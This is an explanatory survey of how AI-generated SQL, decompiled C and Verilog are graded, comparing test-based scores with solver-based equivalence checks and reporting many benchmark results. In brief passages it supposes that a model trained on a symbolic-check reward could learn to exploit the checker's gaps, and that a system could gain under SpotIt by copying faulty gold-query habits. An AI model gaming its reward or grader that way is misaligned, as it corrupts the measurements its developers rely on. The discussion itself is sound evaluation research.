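**candidate(D) = gold(D), for a single test database D**

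Execution accuracy is differential testing with one input, though that input can be very large. The widely used benchmark BIRD has more than 12,000 questions about 95 databases totaling 33.4 gigabytes, according to its website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*.

Even a large database can fail to expose a mistake. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a candidate that omits the condition "salary above 50,000" and passes because every relevant employee in the test data earns more than that. If the data are sparse, many different queries return nothing and so agree. Execution accuracy can also reject a good candidate, for instance one that returns the right columns in a different order.

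*SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong gold query. A BIRD question concerns districts where the average income "exceeds $8000 but is no more than $9000". The gold query uses BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000, which includes 8,000, while one system's query correctly requires more than 8,000. The lowest income in the test data is 8,110, so both queries return the same result and the system gets credit.

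### Sets, bags and lists

A grader also has to decide whether the order of the rows matters and whether repeated rows count. Suppose the gold query returns Ann, Bo, Bo:

| Comparison | What it ignores | Candidate returns Bo, Ann, Bo | Candidate returns Ann, Bo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set | Order and repetition | match | match |
| Bag | Order | match | mismatch |
| List | Nothing | mismatch | mismatch |

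BIRD compares query results as sets by default. This is convenient when a question doesn't say whether to list repeated values, but it is too lenient when order matters. If a question asks for all players from tallest to shortest, a candidate query that lists them in any order passes.

Repetition can still affect a set comparison if the query counts rows, because the count is a value in the result. In one BIRD question about male patients with Behcet disease, the gold query counts examinations and a system's query counts distinct patients. A patient with two matching examinations adds 2 to the first count and 1 to the second, but both queries return 2 on BIRD's test database. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider the question ambiguous, since someone might want either the hospital's workload or the number of patients.

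### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Instead of relying on one test database, a grader can search for a database on which the two queries give different results. No algorithm can settle this for all SQL queries, so VeriEQL, a checker that Klopfenstein and colleagues build on, limits the size of the tables:

**for every database D with at most K rows in each table: candidate(D) = gold(D)**

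VeriEQL starts with a symbolic database, whose tables contain unknown values. It translates each query into constraints that determine which rows appear in the result, and adds the database's rules, such as a requirement that every row have a different identifier. An SMT solver then searches for values that satisfy all these constraints and make the two results differ.

Take these two queries on a table R:

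```
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2
```

With K = 1, the table has one row, whose id is an unknown integer x. The first query returns x if x > 1 and nothing otherwise. The second returns x if x > 2 and nothing otherwise. The results differ when one condition holds and the other doesn't:

**x > 1 and x ≤ 2**

The only solution is x = 2. On a table with the single row id = 2, the first query returns 2 and the second returns nothing. A test database of a million rows would not reveal this difference if no row had id 2.

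The tool starts with K = 1 and raises the bound step by step, so the counterexamples it finds are small and easy to read. As with Alive2's loop bound, a pass covers only cases within the bound. If a table of orders can have only five rows, a query for customers with more than five orders and one for customers with more than six both return nothing, so the checker accepts them as equivalent.

### SpotIt on BIRD

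SpotIt is Klopfenstein and colleagues' method for grading text-to-SQL systems with an extended version of VeriEQL. They added support for text and dates, which real questions often involve. A date, for example, becomes three integers for year, month and day, with constraints for month lengths and leap years. With these additions, the tool could translate 94–97% of query pairs, up from 84–87%, depending on the system under test.

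SpotIt runs every counterexample in SQLite, an ordinary database program, to confirm that the two queries return different results. They did for 93–96% of each system's counterexamples. Ties caused some of the spurious counterexamples. If a query selects the most viewed post and no post has a recorded number of views, VeriEQL's model may return a different post than SQLite does.

The researchers obtained the queries that ten leading systems had generated for 1,533 questions in BIRD's development set, the public part of the benchmark. They ran SpotIt on every query that had passed execution accuracy, with K up to 5 and a 600-second limit on each call to the checker.

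| System | Execution accuracy (rank) | SpotIt (rank) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL 32B | 71.32% (1) | 58.80% (3) | 12.5 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% (2) | 59.84% (1) | 10.7 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% (3) | 55.87% (6) | 13.5 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% (4) | 59.45% (2) | 9.8 |
| CSC-SQL 7B | 69.17% (5) | 58.54% (4) | 10.6 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67% (6) | 56.58% (5) | 11.1 |
| OmniSQL | 66.88% (7) | 54.69% (7) | 12.2 |
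| GSR | 66.49% (8) | 54.56% (8) | 11.9 |
| CHESS | 63.62% (9) | 52.87% (9) | 10.8 |
| SLM-SQL | 63.43% (10) | 51.37% (10) | 12.1 |

Trying each counterexample on all ten systems lowered the scores by up to one more point. CSC-SQL 32B then fell to fourth place with 57.82%. In total, 207 of its queries passed BIRD's test but differed from the gold query on some small database.

The search took less than four seconds on average for the pairs where it found a counterexample. Raising K from 1 to 2 exposed many more differences, but raising it beyond 3 added few. The true number of differences may be higher than the table shows, because SpotIt counts timeouts and unsupported queries as agreement. For CSC-SQL 32B, about 5% of the pairs were unsupported.

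This matters more on harder benchmarks. Klopfenstein and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on 135 questions from Spider 2.0, which has more complicated queries. GPT-5's score fell from 42.2% to 36.3%, but SpotIt supported only 50.9% of the query pairs. Many of the unsupported pairs used window functions, which compute values such as a row's rank among related rows.

### Which query was wrong

To find out what caused the differences, Klopfenstein and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 queries by CSC-SQL 32B for which SpotIt had found a counterexample. The system's query was wrong in 26% of cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the gold query was wrong in the remaining 64%.

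One faulty gold query is meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The values "-" and "+-" both count as normal, but the query's condition is `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the text '+-' on its own as false, so the condition excludes patients with "-" but not those with "+-". On BIRD's test database, the gold query still returns the same date of birth as a correct query. SpotIt could distinguish all ten systems' queries from the gold query.

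On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the test but differed from the gold query under SpotIt. The gold query was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems were wrong in 2.

If the sample of 50 is representative, only about 3.3 of the 12.5 points that CSC-SQL 32B lost under SpotIt were due to errors in its own queries, though the sample is small and the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 5 points. Most of the drop came from questions where the gold query was wrong but the test data didn't expose the fault. On those questions, a correct candidate gets credit by luck under execution accuracy and loses it under SpotIt.

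SpotIt therefore measures how exactly a system reproduces the gold query. This measures correctness better than execution accuracy does only where the gold query is right. A system that had learned to write BETWEEN whenever BIRD's gold queries do would gain on a more careful system under SpotIt, even though its answers would be worse. The new ranking therefore doesn't establish that GenaSQL-2 is more accurate than CSC-SQL 32B.

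### Restricting the search to realistic data

A counterexample may also depend on data that would never occur. One BIRD question asks for a football team's average build-up speed. The system's query uses SQL's average function, which skips missing values. The gold query divides the sum by the total number of rows, including those with missing values. For two rows containing −2 and a missing value, the system's query returns −2 and the gold query returns −1. But the column has no missing values in the benchmark's data.

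SpotIt+ restricts the domain to more realistic databases. It looks for regularities in the test data, such as columns that are never empty, columns with a few fixed values, and the smallest and largest number in each column. A language model then decides which of these regularities are likely to hold for other data too, and it kept 1,916 of the 6,264 found.

This filtering matters because rules inferred from the test data can be too narrow. In the income example, a solver bound by the inferred minimum of 8,110 could not use an income of exactly 8,000, so it would miss the fault in the gold query.

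Tremante and colleagues graded the same ten systems again. Without the realistic constraints, the scores fell by 8.7 to 12.5 points, slightly less than in the original experiment. With them, the scores fell by 6.1 to 8.8 points. CSC-SQL 32B scored 63.43%, just behind GenaSQL-2 with 63.56%. The choice of domain thus accounts for a substantial part of the difference between execution accuracy and SpotIt, but most of it remains.

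*ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise between one test database and a bounded proof. The tool generates several small databases that exercise different parts of a query, such as a join that finds a match and one that doesn't. The user chooses set or bag comparison and whether columns may have missing values. If a candidate passes under one setting and fails under another, the user can see which assumption it depends on.

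### How many gold queries are wrong

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two benchmarks directly. An AI agent tested each gold query step by step against the database and reported possible errors. People then checked every report and looked for similar errors elsewhere. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from the development set, and in 76 of 121 examples (62.8%) from a version of Spider 2.0. An example can have several kinds of error:

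| Error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't match the question | 77 | 37 | Query gives latitude and longitude in the wrong order |
| Author misunderstood the data | 152 | 44 | Query about schools also includes school districts |
| Wrong specialist knowledge | 28 | 9 | "Grades 1 through 12" includes kindergarten |
| Ambiguous question | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to either of two tables |

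The error rates include ambiguous questions, so the share of faulty gold queries is somewhat lower. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) notes that other audits, using different definitions and methods, have reported rates from 7% to more than 50%. Its own check of 200 randomly chosen BIRD questions found errors in 34%.

To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and Zhu checked a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that needed changes. In six cases they also added data to the database so that wrong queries would no longer pass. They then ran 16 systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL rose nine places, while GSR and OpenSearch-SQL each fell nine.

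The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some of the changes in rank may be due to chance, since each question is worth a full percentage point. Jin and Zhu also reworded 19 questions, so a system could have scored higher because of clearer instructions as well as fairer grading.

Faulty grading explains part of CHESS's gain. On 12 questions, CHESS's result changed from wrong to right when Jin and Zhu corrected only the gold query. In 11 of these, the query that CHESS had written for the original benchmark already matched the corrected gold query. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost credit on two questions because its queries had the same mistake as the original gold queries, counting repeated values more than once.

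Zhou and colleagues estimate benchmark error rates with a tool that asks several language models to answer each question. If the models agree with each other but not with the gold query, the gold query is suspect. The tool also accounts for how reliable each model is on similar queries. They estimate that 37% of the development set of BIRD and 27% of the development set of Spider, an older benchmark, contain errors. With so many errors in BIRD, a gap of less than about 5 points between two systems is not statistically meaningful, and the top system cannot be reliably distinguished from the next 20.

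### Language models as judges of queries

A language model can compare a candidate with the question as well as with the gold query, so it can recognize when the candidate follows another reasonable reading of the question. Zeng and colleagues argue that business users often need only "weak" equivalence. Two queries are weakly equivalent if they will most likely give the same results in practice, or would after a trivial edit.

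They also tested whether GPT-4o could judge strict equivalence, using 80 equivalent and 80 inequivalent pairs of queries. It initially classified 61.25% of the equivalent pairs and 90% of the inequivalent pairs correctly. The researchers then added a step that simplifies nested queries and prompted the model to make up a small database, work out the results of both queries, change the database and try again. With these changes, it correctly classified 95% of the equivalent pairs but only 83.75% of the inequivalent ones. A grader could make better use of this method by running both queries on the databases that the model makes up.

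*AgentNLQ* (2026) reports higher agreement between a model judge and human reviewers on real benchmark questions. They disagreed on only four of 235 questions from two BIRD databases, and each time the judge had accepted a query that the reviewer considered wrong. However, the reviewers were on the developers' team and were evaluating the judge's results, so its verdicts may have influenced them.

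The information in the prompt can also affect the verdict. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) finds that LLM judges given the rows a query returns may apply criteria that aren't in their instructions. Leaving the rows out of the prompt corrected this. One judge also caught every faulty gold query that the researchers had identified among BIRD's financial questions.

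Judges are particularly useful for open-ended questions, where the gold query is one of several acceptable answers. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) compares generated queries with human-written gold queries on questions about company databases. In a blind comparison, judges found the generated query adequate or better in 46% of open-ended cases. For questions with one clear answer, they favored the gold query.

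A solver can find a small database on which the queries return different results, and a model judge can propose which query answers the question correctly. A person can then settle the doubtful cases by looking at a few rows of data.

### Repairing the benchmarks

BIRD's developers have corrected the development set more than once. After a cleanup in September 2023, GPT-4's score rose from 46.35% to 49.15%. For a larger revision in November 2025, a team led by five doctoral researchers reviewed every example (BIRD, 2025). But Zhou and colleagues found that 47 of the 68 errors in their sample were unchanged in the new release.

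Other researchers have published their own corrections but disagree about how much needs fixing. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) corrected 259 of the 1,534 examples, and *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412. The first project automatically accepted 1,193 gold queries based on agreement among three language models and had experts review only the rest. This saves work but can miss mistakes that the models share with the gold query's author.

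Benchmark developers should repair the gold queries before making the comparison stricter. SpotIt can help with the repairs, because a gold query is worth checking when many systems differ from it in the same way. Once the gold query is correct, a counterexample on realistic data is strong evidence against the candidate.

Corrections cannot remove all ambiguity, which BIRD's developers regard as inherent in natural language. They plan to add a setting in which a system can ask the user what a question means. A benchmark that doesn't allow such exchanges could store a gold query for each reasonable reading of a question and accept any candidate equivalent to one of those queries.

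## Grading decompiled code: re-executability and equivalence

Decompilation recovers source code from a compiled program, or binary. Security analysts use it to study malware and look for vulnerabilities, and maintainers use it to patch old software whose source code is lost. Compilation discards variable names, types and much of a program's structure, so different source programs can produce the same binary. *D-LiFT* (Zou, Cai et al., 2025) shows two C programs of about 300 characters that differ on almost every line but compile to identical machine code. A grader who compared the text of decompiled code with the original source could therefore reject code that compiles to the same binary.

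The binary is an exact reference because the compiler has settled most of the behavior that C leaves open, such as the result of a signed addition that overflows.

Conventional decompilers, such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays, follow fixed rules. When they cannot recover a type or a name, they print a placeholder, such as "undefined4" for four bytes of unknown type. Their output is hard to read and often doesn't compile. Language models write cleaner C, either by refining a conventional decompiler's output or by working directly from machine code, but they can introduce errors. In an example from Zou and colleagues, Ghidra printed an error code as the hexadecimal number 0x16, which is 22 in decimal. An OpenAI model replaced it with EBUSY, the name of error 16, instead of EINVAL, the name of error 22.

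### Four levels of evidence

Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 53 different metrics in recent research on decompiling with language models. Four kinds of evidence bear on equivalence, from weakest to strongest:

1. **The candidate recompiles.** This says nothing about what it does.
2. **It passes the supplied tests.** Researchers call this re-executability.
3. **It agrees with the reference on generated inputs.** A fuzzer or a solver looks for inputs that the supplied tests missed.
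4. **Someone proves it equivalent.** The result then covers every input in the domain.

Recompilation rates are hard to compare between studies. Ghidra's raw output compiled for 75% of the functions in one experiment described below, 35% in another and about 15% in a third, but the experiments used different functions and different preparation. Kohli and colleagues also note that a function can compile on its own even if the decompiler got its arguments wrong.

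Textual similarity scores cannot replace checks of a function's behavior, because incorrect code can score highly. *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025) describes a function that should return the best match in a list. A model used one variable for both the current match and the best so far, so its version always returns the last match. This incorrect version still scores 0.905 on CodeBERTScore, a common similarity measure.

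### How Decompile-Diverge works

Decompile-Diverge is a benchmark for the third level of evidence. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, describe these steps:

1. From the original source, the tool writes a driver, a small program that turns a file of bytes into arguments for one function and calls it. People wrote the driver for a few functions with complicated arguments.
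2. A coverage-guided fuzzer runs the reference and collects inputs that reach different parts of it. The collection is complete before the tool sees any decompiled code.
3. The tool puts each candidate in place of the original function and replays the same inputs.
4. One build of the candidate detects crashes and endless loops. Another records the return value, the bytes written to output arguments and the global variables, which the tool compares with the reference's final state.

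The comparison masks pointers and leaves out the stack and the heap, whose layout may differ after recompilation. A candidate matches only if it agrees with the reference on every test input. The fuzzer explores only the reference, so it may miss a fault in a branch that the decompiler added. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the match rate as an upper limit on true agreement.

They tested eight systems in nine configurations, as well as raw Ghidra and Hex-Rays. Of 12,133 candidates that passed every supplied test in three existing benchmarks, 4.9% diverged from the reference on a generated input. For Nova, a model that works directly from machine code, the figure reached 13% on one benchmark. In 77% of these cases, the candidate gave a different result without crashing, so a check for crashes alone would have missed them.

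The generated inputs also missed errors in 1.2% of all candidates that both methods scored. These candidates matched on every generated input but failed a supplied test, so a grader should run both the supplied tests and the generated inputs.

### The function decode6

One function in ExeBench, a widely used collection of C functions with tests, converts an index v into a position (x, y) on a grid. It divides the grid into bands six columns wide, with a final band that may have a different width:

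```
decode6(v, width, height):
  D = 6
  col = v / (6 * height)
  maxcol = (width - 4) / 6
  if col >= maxcol:
    D = width - 6 * maxcol
    col = maxcol
  w = v - 6 * height * col
  x = 6 * col + w % D
  y = height - 1 - w / D
```

Division drops the remainder, and % gives it. For v = 100 on a grid 16 wide and 8 high, each full band holds 48 positions, so v falls in the final band, which has D = 4 columns. The offset w is 100 − 96 = 4, and the function returns (12, 6).

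SK2Decompile, a model that refines Hex-Rays output, used a single variable for both the fixed 6 and the changing D. Once that variable becomes 4, the candidate also uses 4 to calculate where the band starts. It gets w = 100 − 4 · 8 · 2 = 36 and returns (8, −2), which is off the grid.

LLM4Decompile made a subtler mistake. *LLM4Decompile* (2024) introduced this family of models trained for decompilation, and the model used here refines Ghidra's output. It replaced the test col ≥ maxcol with v ≥ maxcol · height · 6. The two tests agree for ordinary sizes, but the product can overflow. For a width of 10 billion and a height of 1 billion, it is about 10^19, which exceeds the largest signed 64-bit integer and wraps to a negative number. The new test is then true for v = 0, so the candidate places index 0 in the final band.

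The SK2Decompile and LLM4Decompile versions both passed all ten supplied tests, whose arguments lie between 0 and 124 and never reach the final band. On 100 generated inputs, SK2Decompile's version matched the reference 70 times and LLM4Decompile's 66 times, while raw Ghidra and Hex-Rays output matched every time. SK2Decompile's error is more serious because it occurs on a 16-by-8 grid, whereas LLM4Decompile's overflow matters only if the domain includes enormous grids.

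### More code compiles, but less of it agrees

Existing benchmarks consist mostly of short functions with simple arguments. Liu and colleagues also tested 291 functions from C libraries on GitHub that had no tests of their own:

| System | Compiles | Matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% |
| LLM4Decompile, refining Ghidra | 90% | 62% |
| DeGPT with a Qwen model, refining Ghidra | 74% | 69% |
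| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2, refining Hex-Rays | 80% | 71% |
| GLM-5.2, from machine code | 41% | 28% |

LLM4Decompile's output compiled more often than any other system's, but about three in ten of its compiled functions behaved differently from the original. Nearly all of Ghidra's compiled functions behaved correctly. Only Ghidra matched the original on 77 functions, only LLM4Decompile on 42, and both on 137. Keeping Ghidra's output wherever it compiles and using LLM4Decompile for the rest would therefore get about 87% of functions right, more than either achieves alone.

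Most of the new errors come from details that the models made up. Ghidra or Hex-Rays might show a value as "the four bytes at offset 40", and to turn this into ordinary C, a model has to supply a field name and a type. Among the GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those with an invented field, type or function call diverged, compared with 20% of the others. Harder functions may lead to both more inventions and more errors, so the inventions may not explain the whole gap. DeGPT made few changes to Ghidra's code and introduced few errors.

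None of these systems used the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the experiment shows that build rate and agreement can rank two decompilers in opposite orders.

### Why a decompiler must preserve crashes

An analyst who decompiles a program to look for vulnerabilities needs the decompiled code to preserve them. If a model adds a length check that the binary lacks, because well-written C usually has one, the analyst will conclude that the program is safe when the binary on people's devices is still open to attack. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (Yoda, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about router software, where the flaw may be a missing check that a file opened successfully.

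Refinement of the original C source is the wrong relation for grading decompiled code, because a decompiler has to report what the binary does, even where a translator may have good reason to repair a bug. For example, writing past the end of an array is undefined behavior in C, so a candidate that silently avoids the write would pass a refinement check.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, from 94 open-source projects. Each function had both safe inputs and inputs that trigger the vulnerability. LLM4Decompile produced 183 functions that compiled, and 25 of them no longer crashed on the input that crashes the original. The same was true of 11 of 66 functions that GLM-5.2 produced from machine code. Only 85 functions from Ghidra's raw output compiled, but all of them still crashed.

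LLM4Decompile's output was still useful, since 38% of its functions matched the reference on every input, compared with 27% of Ghidra's. But an analyst knows that something is missing when Ghidra's code fails to compile, and gets no such warning when a crash disappears from the decompiled code. Checking only for the crash isn't enough either, because ten of LLM4Decompile's functions kept the crash but changed some other result.

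### Using the binary to repair the candidate

Decompile-Diverge builds its drivers from source code, which an analyst with an unknown binary doesn't have. CHISEL, the tool Kohli and Sikdar (2026) describe in *CHISEL-ing Back Source Code with AI-enabled Iterative Recovery*, needs only the binary. A model rewrites Ghidra's output, and a fuzzer compares the result with the original. The model gets up to five attempts, and any compiler errors or differing results are added to its prompt.

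The share of candidates that passed a separate set of tests rose from 73.0% to 79.8% on 120 functions, each compiled in eight ways. When the fuzzer compared little more than return values, 17.6% of the candidates it accepted were wrong. That share fell to 9.4% when the fuzzer also compared output buffers, printed text and crashes, and used inputs suited to the argument types.

Most of the remaining errors came from stripped binaries, which lack function names and type information. For stripped binaries, 16.4% of accepted candidates were wrong, compared with 1.7% for unstripped ones. CHISEL reads the argument types from the candidate, so if the candidate has an argument wrong, the fuzzer never tries the inputs that would reveal the mistake.

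A solver can find differences that fuzzing misses. *Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026) gives the example of a function that rejects requests extending past the end of a buffer. A candidate adds the offset and the length as 32-bit unsigned numbers and compares the sum with the buffer's size. With an offset of 4,294,967,295 and a length of 1, the sum wraps around to 0, so the candidate accepts a request it should reject. Random inputs would seldom include such a pair.

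The tool SymDec compares the original and the recompiled binary by symbolic execution, giving priority to code the tests haven't reached. It explores the two programs separately, so they don't need the same branches or instructions. It then runs both binaries on any counterexample the solver finds, and gives the model feedback only on differences that occur in those runs.

Hu and colleagues compiled 120 functions for two kinds of processor at four optimization levels, which gave 960 tasks. From each repair run, they took the first candidate that passed all ten supplied tests. SymDec found a confirmed difference in 4.5% of these candidates, compared with 2.4% for fuzzing.

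To measure the value of the feedback, they gave the same failing candidates to DeepSeek-V4-Flash for one repair attempt:

| Feedback | Passes all ten tests | Confirmed difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | 90.1% | 11.3% |
| Test results and fuzzing | 90.7% | 9.3% |
| Test results and symbolic comparison | 93.3% | 6.3% |

The pass rate rose only slightly, and the rates varied by about two points between repetitions. The fall in confirmed differences is more informative, because those differences include errors that the ten tests can miss.

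SymDec's final candidates passed all ten tests on 97.2% of the tasks, but only 56.5% also completed the symbolic comparison with no differences found. The comparison timed out on 21% and was incomplete on another 16%. Even a completed comparison covers only buffers of a fixed size and ignores files and global variables.

### Proving decompiled code equivalent

Recompiling the candidate sometimes produces machine code identical to the original, which proves that the compiled candidate behaves the same on every input. *Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (2024) calls this approach round-tripping and uses it because an equivalence checker is not always feasible. According to Yoda and colleagues, Meta's model achieved an exact match in 14% of cases. Like the bytecode comparison in the Ladybird port, this test rejects some correct programs.

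Dramko and colleagues' tool, codealign, compares a candidate with the original source without compiling or running either, so it is suitable for malware, which is dangerous to run, and for code that depends on missing libraries. It treats two instructions as equivalent if they perform the same operation on equivalent values under the same conditions, and it handles loops by induction. It also shows which parts of a wrong candidate are right. But like RustAssure's graph comparison, it can reject correct code, such as x + x in place of 2 · x.

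### Symbolic checks as a training signal

Zou and colleagues used a symbolic comparison with the binary to train models that make Ghidra's output more readable. Their reward has four levels:

| Result of the check | Reward |
|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | −3 |
| Return values differ | −2 |
| Number of external function calls differs | −1.5 |
| Passes all checks | Between −1 and 1, depending on readability |

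Readable code that fails a check therefore always scores below hard-to-read code that passes. The reward does not depend on similarity to the original source, so any correct version can earn full credit.

Before training, the three small models broke between 34% and 54% of the functions that Ghidra had decompiled correctly. Across 725 such functions per model, training corrected wrong behavior in 73 outputs and introduced it in 13. It also fixed 339 compilation errors and caused 56. The main result, that the trained models improved 55.3% more functions, is weaker evidence because Zou and colleagues measured it with the score they had also used as the reward.

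The checker could analyze 80.7% of the functions tested, and its verdict was right for 94.5% of a hand-checked sample. It counts calls to external functions without comparing their arguments, so a candidate that writes the wrong data to a file can pass. It also assumes that each call returns a fixed value, such as 0, which can leave error-handling code unchecked. A model trained for long enough might learn to exploit either gap.

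The results of symbolic execution can also help a model when they are included in its input. Feng and Saha (2025), in *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, trained models to simplify obfuscated C programs. Some models also received path conditions and test inputs that KLEE had generated from the original program. For GPT-4.1-mini, this raised the "semantic score" from 86.1 to 94.7 on programs with disguised arithmetic. But the score compares only how many test cases KLEE generates for each program. A function that returns x + 1 and one that returns x − 1 each have a single path, so they would get a perfect score even though they never return the same result.

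## Equivalence checking of hardware designs written by language models

Engineers describe a digital chip in code, usually in a language such as Verilog. This register-transfer-level (RTL) code specifies what the chip's registers (small memory cells) hold after each clock tick and how its logic computes the outputs. Synthesis software turns the RTL into a network of logic gates, and other tools then lay out the gates on silicon.

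Chip designers routinely check that two versions of a design are equivalent after rewriting RTL, after synthesis and after late changes (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*). An error that reaches the factory can force the company to manufacture the chip again, and verification takes an estimated 60–70% of development cost and time. Benchmarks now use the same tools to compare RTL that a language model writes from a description with a hidden "golden" design.

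### The miter

To compare two circuits, a checker joins them into a larger circuit called a miter, which feeds the same inputs to both. Each pair of corresponding outputs goes through an XOR gate, which gives 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, and an OR gate combines the results. The circuits are equivalent if no input can make the miter output 1. A SAT solver, which handles formulas of true-or-false variables, searches for such an input.

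Suppose the reference adds two bits, a and b. Its sum output is a XOR b and its carry output is a AND b. The candidate has the same carry but computes the sum as a OR b. The miter's output is

**((a XOR b) XOR (a OR b)) OR ((a AND b) XOR (a AND b))**

The second half is always 0. The first half is 1 only when a and b are both 1, so the solver returns that input. For that input, the candidate outputs sum 1 and carry 1, which represents 3 instead of 2.

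For a combinational circuit, which has no memory, this single question covers every input. In *RTLREX*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of equivalence to check RTL that a model-guided tool recovers from a gate-level circuit or a table of inputs and outputs. The tool recovered equivalent RTL for all 30 gate-level circuits in a contest benchmark. Simulation can also prove equivalence when a circuit is small enough to simulate on every input. One of their examples has 16 input bits, so they ran all 65,536 combinations.

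### Circuits with memory

The output of a sequential circuit also depends on its registers, and therefore on earlier inputs. The checker has to compare the two designs over a series of clock cycles, starting from the state that each enters after a reset. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FSM*, write the miter's output as

**D = d₀ OR d₁ OR … OR d_T**

where d_t is 1 if the outputs differ in cycle t. The solver looks for a sequence of inputs that makes D equal to 1.

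The choice of T matters, as it does for any bounded check. Suppose the reference counts from 0 to 9 and starts again, while the candidate counts from 0 to 15:

| Cycle | 0 | 1 | … | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | … | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate | 0 | 1 | … | 9 | 10 | 11 |

A check of the first ten cycles, 0 to 9, accepts the candidate because the mistake first appears in the eleventh. A counter that should wrap after a million cycles would need a check more than a million cycles long.

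If the checker can match each register in one design with a register in the other, it can avoid these long runs. It treats the current register values as extra inputs and the next values as extra outputs, which leaves a combinational problem. For the two counters, the solver can set both registers to 9 and find in one step that one goes to 0 and the other to 10.

Starting from arbitrary register values can also cause false alarms. Suppose a third counter, also four bits wide, returns to 0 when its value is 9 or more, while the reference does so only when its value is exactly 9. The two are equivalent after a reset. But if both registers held 12, the reference would go to 13 and the third counter to 0, so the solver reports a difference that can never occur. The checker can rule this out by assuming that the outputs have agreed for two consecutive cycles instead of one. In the second of those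 cycles, both counters must hold the same value from 0 to 9, and they behave the same from there. This method is called k-induction, where k is the number of consecutive cycles in which the outputs are assumed to agree.

Registers are usually easy to match after synthesis because the tools tend to keep them, but a language model may choose entirely different ones. For example, a controller with four states can store its state as a two-bit number or use a separate bit for each state. Both can be correct, but if the reference uses one encoding and the generated design uses the other, the checker needs a relation between them, like the simulation relations that link two software loops.

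### Testbenches and formal checks in benchmarks

Most hardware benchmarks still use differential testing. VerilogEval, for example, a common benchmark with 156 tasks, compares the candidate with a reference on a fixed set of inputs. A testbench is a program that feeds chosen inputs to a simulated design and checks its outputs. *AutoVeriFix* (2025) defines a testbench's false positive rate as the percentage of designs that pass although they are wrong.

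FormalEval, a 2025 tool by Jiang, Wang and colleagues, replaces the testbench with sequential equivalence checking. According to Zheng and colleagues, it either proves that the generated RTL matches the reference or returns a counterexample, which can also guide the next attempt. A trained classifier is no substitute for such a check, since one that Zheng and colleagues review judged equivalence correctly for only 68.1% of RTL pairs.

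In *NotSoTiny*, Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) measured how much the two methods' results can differ. They took designs from Tiny Tapeout, a program that lets hobbyists, students and engineers have small circuits manufactured on shared chips. For each task, they removed one module from a design and asked a model to rewrite it, given the rest of the design. The open-source tool Yosys then built a miter and applied a combinational check, followed by induction over up to 30 cycles.

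Between 95% and 97% of the modules with valid syntax passed the projects' own testbenches. Far fewer passed the formal check:

| Model | Valid syntax | Proved equivalent | Partition coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 86.8% | 23.4% | 66.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% | 20.9% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7% | 20.7% | 59.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 76.6% | 19.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.4% | 14.7% | 43.0% |
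| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |

If the testbench pass rate also holds for Qwen3-Coder, about seven in ten of its modules that passed the tests were not proved equivalent. But the testbenches are unusually weak. The median project has only one assertion to check its outputs, and its tests run about 67% of the code. A professional team's testbench should catch many more errors.

The models also had no written description of the missing module and had to infer its behavior from the surrounding code. Some of their modules may have worked in the complete design but differed from the original on inputs the rest of the design never sends. The score also groups refuted modules with those the checker could not decide. The formal results therefore understate how often the models wrote usable code, while the testbench results greatly overstate it.

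The last column gives partial credit. Yosys divides a design into partitions, which are pieces of logic that it can compare separately, and the measure is

**partition coverage = equivalent partitions / all partitions**

A module with two correct partitions out of three scores 67% instead of 0. This distinguishes a nearly correct module from a mostly wrong one, but the partitions can differ greatly in difficulty. A multiplier with correct status signals and a wrong product could score well and still be useless. Ghorab and colleagues suspect that models often solve the simpler partitions and do worse on the ones that contain the most logic.

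Ghorab and colleagues compared each reference in the benchmark with an identical copy of itself and kept only the tasks that passed, which reduced 3,062 tasks to 1,114. A candidate for one of the excluded tasks could have failed even if it had reproduced the reference exactly. The scores therefore cover only designs that this checking script can handle.

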